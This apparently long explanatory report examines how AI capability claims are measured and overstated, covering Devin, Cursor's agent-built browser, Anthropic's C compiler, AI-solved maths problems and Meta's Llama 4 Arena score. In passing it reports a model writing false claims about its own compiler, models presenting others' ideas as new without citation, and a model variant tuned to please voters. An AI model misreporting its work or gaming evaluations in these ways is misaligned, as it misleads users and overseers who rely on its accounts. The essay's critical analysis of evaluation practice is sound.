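| Upwork video, March 2024 | One job, attempts unknown | Cognition | Working code and a report |
| SWE-bench, March 2024 | 79 of 570 (13.9%) | Cognition, by random draw from a fixed set | The project's tests passed |
| Answer.AI trial, January 2025 | 3 of 20 (15%) | The testers, from their own work | The testers judged the result useful |
| Cognition's merge rate, November 2025 | 67% | Mostly customers | Someone merged the change |

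Cognition overstated what the Upwork video showed, but all the figures in the table can be correct. They cover at least three versions of Devin over 20 months, and even a single version would have scored differently on each measure because the measures select and count tasks differently. The impossible Railway task, for example, took up more than a day of the Answer.AI trial and became one of 20 results. SWE-bench could not have deliberately included it, because every SWE-bench task comes from a problem that somebody had solved. A developer choosing material for a launch video would have left it out. It would have counted in the merge rate only if Devin had opened a pull request, and a customer who knew Railway well would never have assigned it.

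A new customer wants to know how often Devin will finish the kind of work they have. To answer that, Cognition would need to publish how many tasks of each type people started and how many led to a merged change still in use some months later.

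## Cursor's AI-built web browser

In January 2026 the coding startup Cursor published the entire code of a web browser that its agents had written, so outsiders could try it. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, had hundreds of agents working on it at once. They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Cursor posted on 14 January with a short video of pages on screen.

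Lin worded the post cautiously. He called the browser an "ambitious goal" and wrote that agents could make "real progress" on such projects, but he never said that it worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, made a bolder claim on X, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". He added that it "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, as Goldman reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). Some coverage left out that qualification, including The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, whose headline went on to credit the agents with "a working browser".

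### Thirty-four errors

Cursor's browser is written in Rust, so its code must be compiled before it can run. Some mistakes only produce warnings, but an error stops the compiler from producing a program. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that an attempt to compile the public code produced 34 errors and 94 warnings. The number of errors is a poor guide to how much was wrong, because one mistake can cause several errors and fixing it can reveal more.

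The project was also failing its automated checks. Many software teams have a server compile and test the code after each change, and they normally accept the change only if it passes. Recent changes to Cursor's browser had gone into the main version despite failures. Some of these failures came from faults in the files that configure the checks, so those are weaker evidence than the failed build.

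Programmers save their work in commits, which record each change and let anyone restore the code as it stood at that point. embedding-shapes tried the last 100 commits, found none that compiled cleanly, and concluded that the browser had seemingly never worked. The last 100 commits can't establish that, because the project had nearly 30,000, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview about the browser by the programmer Simon Willison. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's February follow-up, gives the agents' peak rate as about 1,000 commits an hour, at which 100 commits would take six minutes. Neighbouring commits also tend to share mistakes, so the 100 failures are not independent.

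embedding-shapes did not find an explicit false statement in Lin's post. The complaint was that Lin had implied success, with a video and talk of "meaningful progress", while leaving out build instructions and any version known to work. As a minimum, embedding-shapes wanted a browser that compiles and can display a trivial web page. Truell's "kind of works" was a more definite claim, and nobody outside Cursor could confirm it from the latest public code.

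Lin replied on the forum Hacker News under the username wilsonzlin. He called the public code repository a "live incubator" for research on groups of agents. He wrote that the system could leave the code incomplete for a time but did converge, and that he had now added a newer version that fixed the builds.

Lin later explained that the broken builds resulted from a design choice. When Cursor required correct code before every commit, one small error could halt the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore tolerated small errors, which other agents soon fixed, and the error rate stayed roughly constant. This explanation fits the 100 failed commits, because with hundreds of agents at work, some part of the code would nearly always be broken. The January post did not mention the trade-off. Lin now thinks such a system needs a separate, clean version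 that an agent regularly repairs for release. If Cursor had published such a version in January, it would have answered embedding-shapes's main objection.

### The repaired version

Willison (2026) compiled the newer version on a Mac, using instructions that Cursor had just added, and called the results "very impressive" in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign, and his own blog was legible. He had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and thought he might have been off by three years. He did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome soon.

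Lin then showed Willison the browser loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but a little slow. The browser could not yet run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive features on the web. One agent had switched JavaScript off while others were still building the engine for it. Truell's announcement had listed that engine among the browser's parts.

It is unclear, even from Lin's February post, how much of the repair people did by hand. Lin presented the new version as the system's own progress, but some critics on Hacker News believed he had fixed it himself, and one asked him to show what he had done.

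Specialists thought poorly of the code. Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the open-source browser engine Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti" (Buntz, *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, 2026). Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. A change would take about four times as long as in a system that scores a good 4. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but the scores are consistent with Terzian's assessment. Neither assessment contradicts Willison's, since a browser can display pages and still be very hard to improve.

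### The dispute over "from scratch"

Truell had written that the part of the browser that displays pages was "from-scratch in Rust with HTML parsing, CSS cascade, layout" and more. HTML and CSS are the languages that define a page's content and appearance. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, concluded that the browser was "just servo" with extra steps after finding that the project's outside libraries included Servo's code for reading both languages and QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine.

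Lin answered that agents were developing many major parts themselves, including the JavaScript engine and most of the page layout. They were building the engine in a copy of his earlier JavaScript project. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed in the thread that the browser used Taffy for two modern kinds of layout. The code for older kinds seemed to be custom, and similar but not identical to Servo's, though the developer had not compared them closely. Willison also took the obvious display faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. On this evidence, the project was not just Servo, as nindalf had claimed, though Truell was wrong to list HTML parsing among the parts made from scratch.

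The agents had chosen nearly all the libraries. One agent added QuickJS as a stopgap because other agents had not finished the project's own JavaScript engine. Lin admitted that his instructions had never specified which libraries were acceptable, and in a later run he listed the ones agents must not use. Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, was still describing a browser built "from scratch" at a conference in April 2026.

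The project's size also depends on what one counts. Lin reported over 1 million lines, Topoleski 1.3 million and Truell more than 3 million. Buntz found 3.16 million in the repository's Rust files, including other people's code, test material and the agents' working notes. More code is also not necessarily an achievement. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, told The Register (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*) that Servo and another browser project, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each.

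embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days with a single agent. It has 20,000 lines and uses no outside Rust libraries, although it leaves images and text to the operating system. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his blog well, with one image missing. A skilled programmer directed that agent throughout, whereas Lin wanted to find out whether hundreds of agents could coordinate without direction. The small browser therefore doesn't refute Cursor's claim about autonomy, but it does show that displaying a few pages takes far less than a million lines and a swarm of agents.

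### Anthropic's C compiler

On 5 February 2026, three weeks after Cursor's post, Anthropic published a compiler for the C programming language. Sixteen copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler's 100,000 lines of code in two weeks. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the compiler could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and that it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

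| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Hundreds; Lin later said about 2,000 at the peak | 16 |
| Longest run or total time | About a week | Two weeks |
| Cost | Not published | Just under $20,000 |
| Test results at launch | None | 99% on most test suites |
| Faults listed at launch | None for the browser | Five |
| Earlier failures | Failed ways of organising agents | Weaker results from earlier models |

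Carlini listed specific faults in the compiler. It relied on GCC, a standard compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. It could not build every project, and its source code was less polished than an expert's. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini had tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that already worked.

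The repository's front page, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, opens with a warning from a human: "I do not recommend you use this code!" The human also warns that the rest of the page, which Claude wrote, may contain false claims. Claude's text describes the compiler as a drop-in replacement for GCC, but Carlini writes in his post that it isn't one yet.

Outsiders soon found faults that Carlini had not listed. The "Hello world" example on the front page, normally the simplest program a compiler can handle, failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test, also tried to build the Linux kernel. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but joining them into one program failed with about 40,000 errors. This does not disprove Carlini's claim, because the tester seems to have used Claude's assembler, while Anthropic's video used GCC's.

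The same tester built the database program SQLite with both compilers. The version built with Claude's compiler gave correct answers but took 737 times as long on a benchmark as GCC's unoptimised version, 2 hours and 6 minutes compared with 10.3 seconds. A single query accounted for about 98% of the longer time. On the other 41 operations combined, Claude's version was roughly ten to fifteen times slower. Carlini had disclosed that the compiler's output was slow, but readers could not tell from this how slow it was.

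Randomly generated programs exposed a more serious weakness. Regehr (2026), a specialist in compiler testing, cites results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another. Such programs are unusual by design, so the compiler should mistranslate ordinary code less often. A likely reason for the gap from the 99% pass rate is that Carlini's agents had worked through failing tests one by one until nearly all passed, but had no chance to fix the compiler for the random programs in advance.

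Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation", explaining that Claude had no internet access while writing it. A commenter on the forum Tildes, in a thread also titled *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, objected that Claude had presumably seen existing compilers in training. The objection is sound, since "clean-room" usually means that the programmers have not seen the code they are replacing. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

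### What a public repository leaves out

All these checks depended on public code. embedding-shapes could refute the impression of a working browser within two days, and Willison could confirm three days later that the repaired version worked. Neither could have done so from an edited video. Readers can also use the commit history to test claims about speed. If nearly 30,000 commits is the full total, the agents averaged at most about 180 an hour over a week, well below their peak of 1,000 an hour.

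However, a repository may not contain the prompts, which Lin considers more important than the model or the software around it. His January post did not include the instructions for building the browser. Carlini published the short script that kept his agents running but only summarised his prompt.

Human steering is also hard to see in finished code. Lin told Willison that nobody could redirect the agents during a run, only stop them. But Cursor rewrote the instructions between runs because "we wanted to see success", adding explicit time limits, for example, after agents neglected speed. Carlini never debugged the code with Claude, but he kept writing new tests as he noticed its mistakes. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he devised a way to split the problem by compiling most files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. Both developers could truthfully say that agents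 wrote the code without active human help, but people had worked out much of what the agents needed to succeed.

Abandoned attempts may leave no trace in the published history. Lin had started the browser as a personal project in November 2025, and the design of an early version could not be extended into a full browser. Cursor then began a new repository. Lin described several failed ways of organising the agents in useful detail, but never said how many runs Cursor had made. Carlini, by contrast, disclosed that earlier Claude models had failed at his task, which was to build a compiler. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could not build large projects.

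It is not known how much Cursor spent on the browser. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which it says would have cost several million dollars at list prices. That would be more than a hundred times what Anthropic spent on its compiler. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

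## Open mathematics problems solved by AI

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, which range from minor questions to some of the hardest in number theory and combinatorics. Weil deleted the post, and Futurism's *Do the Math* compared the result to copying someone else's homework.

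Much of the confusion came from the word "open". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website erdosproblems.com, said that he lists a problem as open if he does not know of a solution, so one may still exist in a paper he has not seen. Finding such papers helps mathematicians, but it is not evidence that a model can prove anything new.

AI has since solved many problems that really were open. The first autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem that Terence Tao confirmed dates from 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In September, OpenAI released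 a proof by its agents, with a computer-checkable version, on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to the proof, solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time when a smooth external force is applied. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call AI's solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems "a watershed moment".

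These results show that AI can solve open problems, but it is harder to establish how often it succeeds, what that costs and how much people help.

### Unreported failures

Tao (2026) argued in a social media post on 17 January that public reports give a distorted picture of AI's success rate in mathematics. A person or company whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to report the failure, and a reported failure is less likely to go viral than a success. In April, he described the results so far as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

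Tao returned to the subject in a July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which he then published as the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He writes the general claim about AI as a sentence with blanks to fill in: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will be able to do some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. Two people can accept that sentence and still disagree about how to fill in nearly every blank.

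Announcements normally state the task, but Tao finds that they often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used or the overlap with earlier literature. He does not treat these omissions as a reason to doubt AI's ability. In most of the essay, he asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and considers how mathematicians should respond.

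Overlap with earlier work is the hardest of these to measure. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range that starts with a model reproducing a solution from its training data. Further along, the model combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians do in much of their own research. Experts may need a long time to decide where a proof falls in this range.

Adamczewski, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom add a fifth gap to Tao's four: developers do not systematically compare models on the same problems. When OpenAI announces that a new model has proved something, outsiders can't tell whether last year's model or a competitor's could have proved it too. The unit distance proof also illustrates the problem of unreported failures. OpenAI found the proof while testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old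 Math Problem*). Without knowing how many problems were in the collection, nobody can work out the model's success rate.

### Four disclosures and their denominators

The mathematicians Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a public database that records both failed and successful attempts on open problems. In January 2026 Tao put the success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". More than 600 Erdős problems were then open, so one pass through the list at that rate would produce roughly 6 to 12 solutions. Tao noted that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems and that the typical Erdős problem was still out of reach, which someone who saw only the announcements might not have realized.

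Google DeepMind published a more detailed account early in 2026, after running an agent on about 700 Erdős problems. The agent's own checks reduced its output to about 200 candidate solutions. Human experts judged 63 of these to be technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The others relied on loopholes or slips in the problem's wording. Of the 13 meaningful solutions, five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature. Google DeepMind could have reported a success rate of 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on whether it counted all technically correct solutions, only the meaningful ones, or only the apparently new ones.

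On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in fields ranging from sphere packing to quantum complexity, all from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $200 per result. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model turned each one into a computer-checkable proof. OpenAI also released the model's account of how it reached each solution.

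OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" and did not say how many problems it had tried. Willison (2026) praised the level of transparency but pointed out that OpenAI had said nothing about the problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. He also wanted to see the prompts.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it said it had given the model, or about 9% (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), so people had little room to steer the model towards an answer. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of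 thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error rate could be higher than three in 722, because nobody could have checked the other 719 so quickly. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

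| Disclosure | Problems tried | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven, January 2026 | Open Erdős problems | 1–2% | A solution to the problem |
| Google DeepMind, early 2026 | About 700 | 13 (1.9%), of which 5 seemed new | A correct answer to the intended question |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 | A solution or substantial progress |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 (9%) | A solution or progress |

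AI improved greatly in the nine months between the table's 1% and 9% results, but the difference between those percentages doesn't measure by how much. OpenAI counted partial progress as well as full solutions, and a partial result is usually easier to get. Its 4,000 problems also came from many fields, and nobody has shown that they were as hard on average as the Erdős problems.

The set of open Erdős problems also changes. Suppose a model can solve 12 of 600 open problems. On its first pass, it solves 2% of them. Bloom then marks those 12 as solved, and on a second pass the same model solves none. The success rate on the problems still open can therefore fall while AI is improving.

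### Tests that fix the denominator in advance

One remedy is to choose the problems in advance and publish every result. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten small theorems from their own research that they had proved but not published. They gave everyone a week to try, then released their own proofs. In the organisers' tests, AI models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

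OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems, including the ones it thought had failed. Its chief scientist believed six were probably right. A few days later, the company concluded that its proof of the second problem was wrong and revised the number to at least five. Because the list of problems was fixed, the error stayed on the record as a failure.

The list did not fix the number of tries, however. OpenAI explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and asked the model to expand parts of its proofs after experts had commented. For some problems they presented the best of a few attempts. The model was also still in training, so the ten attempts did not all come from the same version. It could solve two of the problems at the start of the week and, in OpenAI's estimate, at least three more by the end. OpenAI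 acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The organisers had barred human mathematical input but had no way of checking who followed that rule.

For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that university teams had built around publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems and received no further human input. One system failed to produce a solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. Thirty mathematicians graded them without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two experts in the field graded each solution.

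For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received a passing grade, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem in stochastic partial differential equations. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

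The seven passes combine the work of four systems, and a panel of referees had to pick out the correct proofs. However, the organisers chose problems that were difficult for AI. They first tried several public models on the candidates for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the final ten. They also dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from existing papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from unsolved problems, unlike First Proof, which uses problems already known to have solutions because somebody has solved them. Bloom selected 65 of the 652 problems still open on his website, choosing only those where a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski stated these as 68 conjectures. Each of five models had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet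 access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. This difference is small. By the same Wilson interval used for the Devin trial, 2 out of 68 is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 10%, and 0 out of 68 with a rate of up to about 5%.

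Repeated runs make the difference between the models more convincing. GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. Each of the other models had failed on both. GPT-6 Astra could solve these two problems reliably and nearly all the others rarely or never, so 3% is not its chance of solving any given problem.

Failed attempts made up most of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's run on the benchmark. Its two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, or $465 together, while Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the whole run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Reporting only the cost of the successes would have made the results look about forty times cheaper. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results also covers only the problems that the model solved.

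In the main run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved Erdős's first problem, a famous question about sets of whole numbers that dates back to 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom had calculated the model's spending at another model's lower prices because OpenAI had not yet announced prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the actual prices, this attempt cost $405, which was over budget, so they left it out of the score and reported it separately, with further attempts on larger budgets. Those attempts brought the total to 5 conjectures out of 68, for more than $220,000 of computing.

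The benchmark's problems reflect Bloom's taste, and seven of them concern Sidon sets. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to put it into a form that a computer can check, so the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. The 3% can't be compared with OpenAI's 9% in October, because Bloom picked problems for their difficulty and the October results came from a newer model.

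### What a computer-checked proof settles

Many of these results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which checks that the theorem the model proved is identical to a trusted copy of the conjecture. It then confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the whole argument. A proof that passes is correct even if it was written to fool the checker. Readers do not have to trust the developer or have access to the model, which is especially important when the model is unreleased.

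The remaining risk is that the Lean statement may not match the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. All nine proofs were valid, but the statements came from seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously solved. For the other three, the agent settled two of the three parts of one problem, only a variant of another, and two of three possible readings of the last. To reduce this risk in his own benchmark, Bloom reviewed each machine-translated Lean statement.

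A Lean proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the search cost or who wrote the prompts. The ten results of August 2026 all had Lean proofs, but the success rate is still unknown. A proof can also be valid without people being able to follow it. Tao notes that Bloom's website has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them. He worries that AI's polished writing makes the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. The First Proof referees similarly found that AI solutions often treated routine steps in meticulous detail and skimmed over the most difficult ones.

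### Credit for earlier work

A Lean proof also does not show where its ideas came from, and this has caused the most bitter disputes. Wood, a mathematician who commented on the unit distance proof in May, said it did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. She told Scientific American that this would have been "professional malpractice" for a human who knew those results (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*).

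In June a group of mathematicians and other scholars responded to such problems with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They warn that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, and object to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They ask researchers to disclose the tools and computing they used, and call on joint projects with industry to meet the same standards. They do not ask anyone to report failed attempts, so a company could follow the declaration fully without disclosing its total number of attempts.

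In its announcement of the ten August results, OpenAI originally said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, published with a collaborator in 2016, but presents it as new. Miller accused OpenAI of ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way". The key step in the group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

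Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less harsh. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. His view fits the evidence from First Proof better than Miller's. Several AI solutions to one First Proof problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. The organisers wrote that such work from a human would have been flagged as plagiarism. Current models seem to omit citations often, so deliberate concealment is a less likely explanation. But OpenAI chose to publish the results and to describe how new they were.

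OpenAI corrected the statement about a decade without progress. It told Howlett that it took responsibility for the correctness of the work and planned small updates to the paper. It also defended naming the model as the source of the arguments, saying that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. Alper and colleagues hold that credit belongs to people and should not go to automated systems. Both sides want an honest account of who did what, but they disagree about whether a model can be credited at all, given that it learned from the published work of thousands of mathematicians.

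The Navier–Stokes proof also raised a question about unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working privately on closely related problems for about a year, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that some 10,000 agents reached the result in 88 hours, at a cost OpenAI put in the millions of dollars.

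Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private Codex material had contributed. OpenAI replied that it had not accessed their data while pursuing the proof, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the two approaches appeared different. However, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Comparing the two proofs can show whether the arguments are similar, but only OpenAI has the training records that could settle whether the pair's data contributed.

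For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI set up procedures for revising the papers and their citations, and committed to better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. The size of the October release makes its citations much harder to check. In August, outside experts needed several days to trace the sources of two of the ten results, and in October they had 722 manuscripts to go through.

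## Benchmark scores: Meta's Llama 4 and the logs of agent tests

Even when organisers fix the problems in advance, as First Proof's did, a developer can still choose which version of a model to enter. When Meta publicised a leaderboard score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025, the score came from a different version of the model.

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, a website now simply called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Models face different opponents, so ranking them by the share of votes won would be unfair. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R chosen to match the recorded votes as closely as possible. Leaving ties aside, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

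1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the votes, and one rated 20 points above should win about 53%.

### Second place for an unreleased version

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, claimed that Maverick offered the best ratio of performance to cost in its class. The same sentence cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put Llama 4 in second place. Meta had disclosed that a special version earned the score, but a reader could easily miss that customers were getting a different one. The experimental version's score is also poor support for a claim about the value of the version customers received.

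Testers soon noticed the difference, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta replied that it tries out many variants, and Arena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised ones. In a statement on 8 April, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

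Arena also released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and both answers. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted its ranking statistically for length and formatting, Llama 4 dropped from second place to fifth. Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

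That rank partly reflects voters' tastes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of 101 models at launch on an index of capabilities. The Decoder also noted that many models on Arena had nearly equal scores, so a small difference could move a model down several places.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. He attributed reports of uneven quality to outside services that were still setting the models up. His denial is compatible with what Arena found, because Arena has no fixed answers to memorise and a developer can tune a model to please voters without seeing their questions.

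### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions on Arena before the launch. They analysed records of 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity, which helped them trace unnamed models to their developers.

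Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in March, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for vision models, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number 27 but replaces Meta's name with "one provider".

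A developer could test variants privately, see all their scores and publish only one. The scores of Meta's other variants remain private, so outsiders can't work out how much Meta gained by choosing which score to publish. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating the leaderboard after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few match-ups.

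### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of R. Each measured score differs from R by a random error because Arena has a limited number of votes. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

A single score has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard errors too high. The chance that all 27 stay below that level is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one exceeds it. To find the expected value of the highest score, multiply each possible error by the probability density that it is the largest of the 27, and add up the results:

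E[highest score] = R + σ ∫ z × 27 φ(z) Φ(z)²⁶ dz ≈ R + 2.0σ

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. If the best variant has error z, the other 26 must all have errors below z. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score, on average, about two standard errors too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

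The rating gain from choosing the best of 27 variants depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models and no ties, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. Choosing the best of 27 would therefore add about 22 points at 1,000 votes and 13 at 3,000. A model with a 22-point advantage should win only about 53% of its match-ups, which few users would notice, but the advantage can move it up several places on the leaderboard.

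Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two real variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

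Variants usually differ in quality, in which case part of the best one's lead is real. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the standard error, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would have an expected lead of about 31 points over the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. Customers get the real half only if the developer releases that variant.

### Arena's reply and its rules since

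The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer submitting more and more variants, and reported in their summary that testing ten raises the highest score by about 100 points. In their main text they give about 50 points for twenty variants, which is hard to reconcile with the summary. Arena replied that the result depended on an assumption about how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

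Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality. The 100 points look far too high as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

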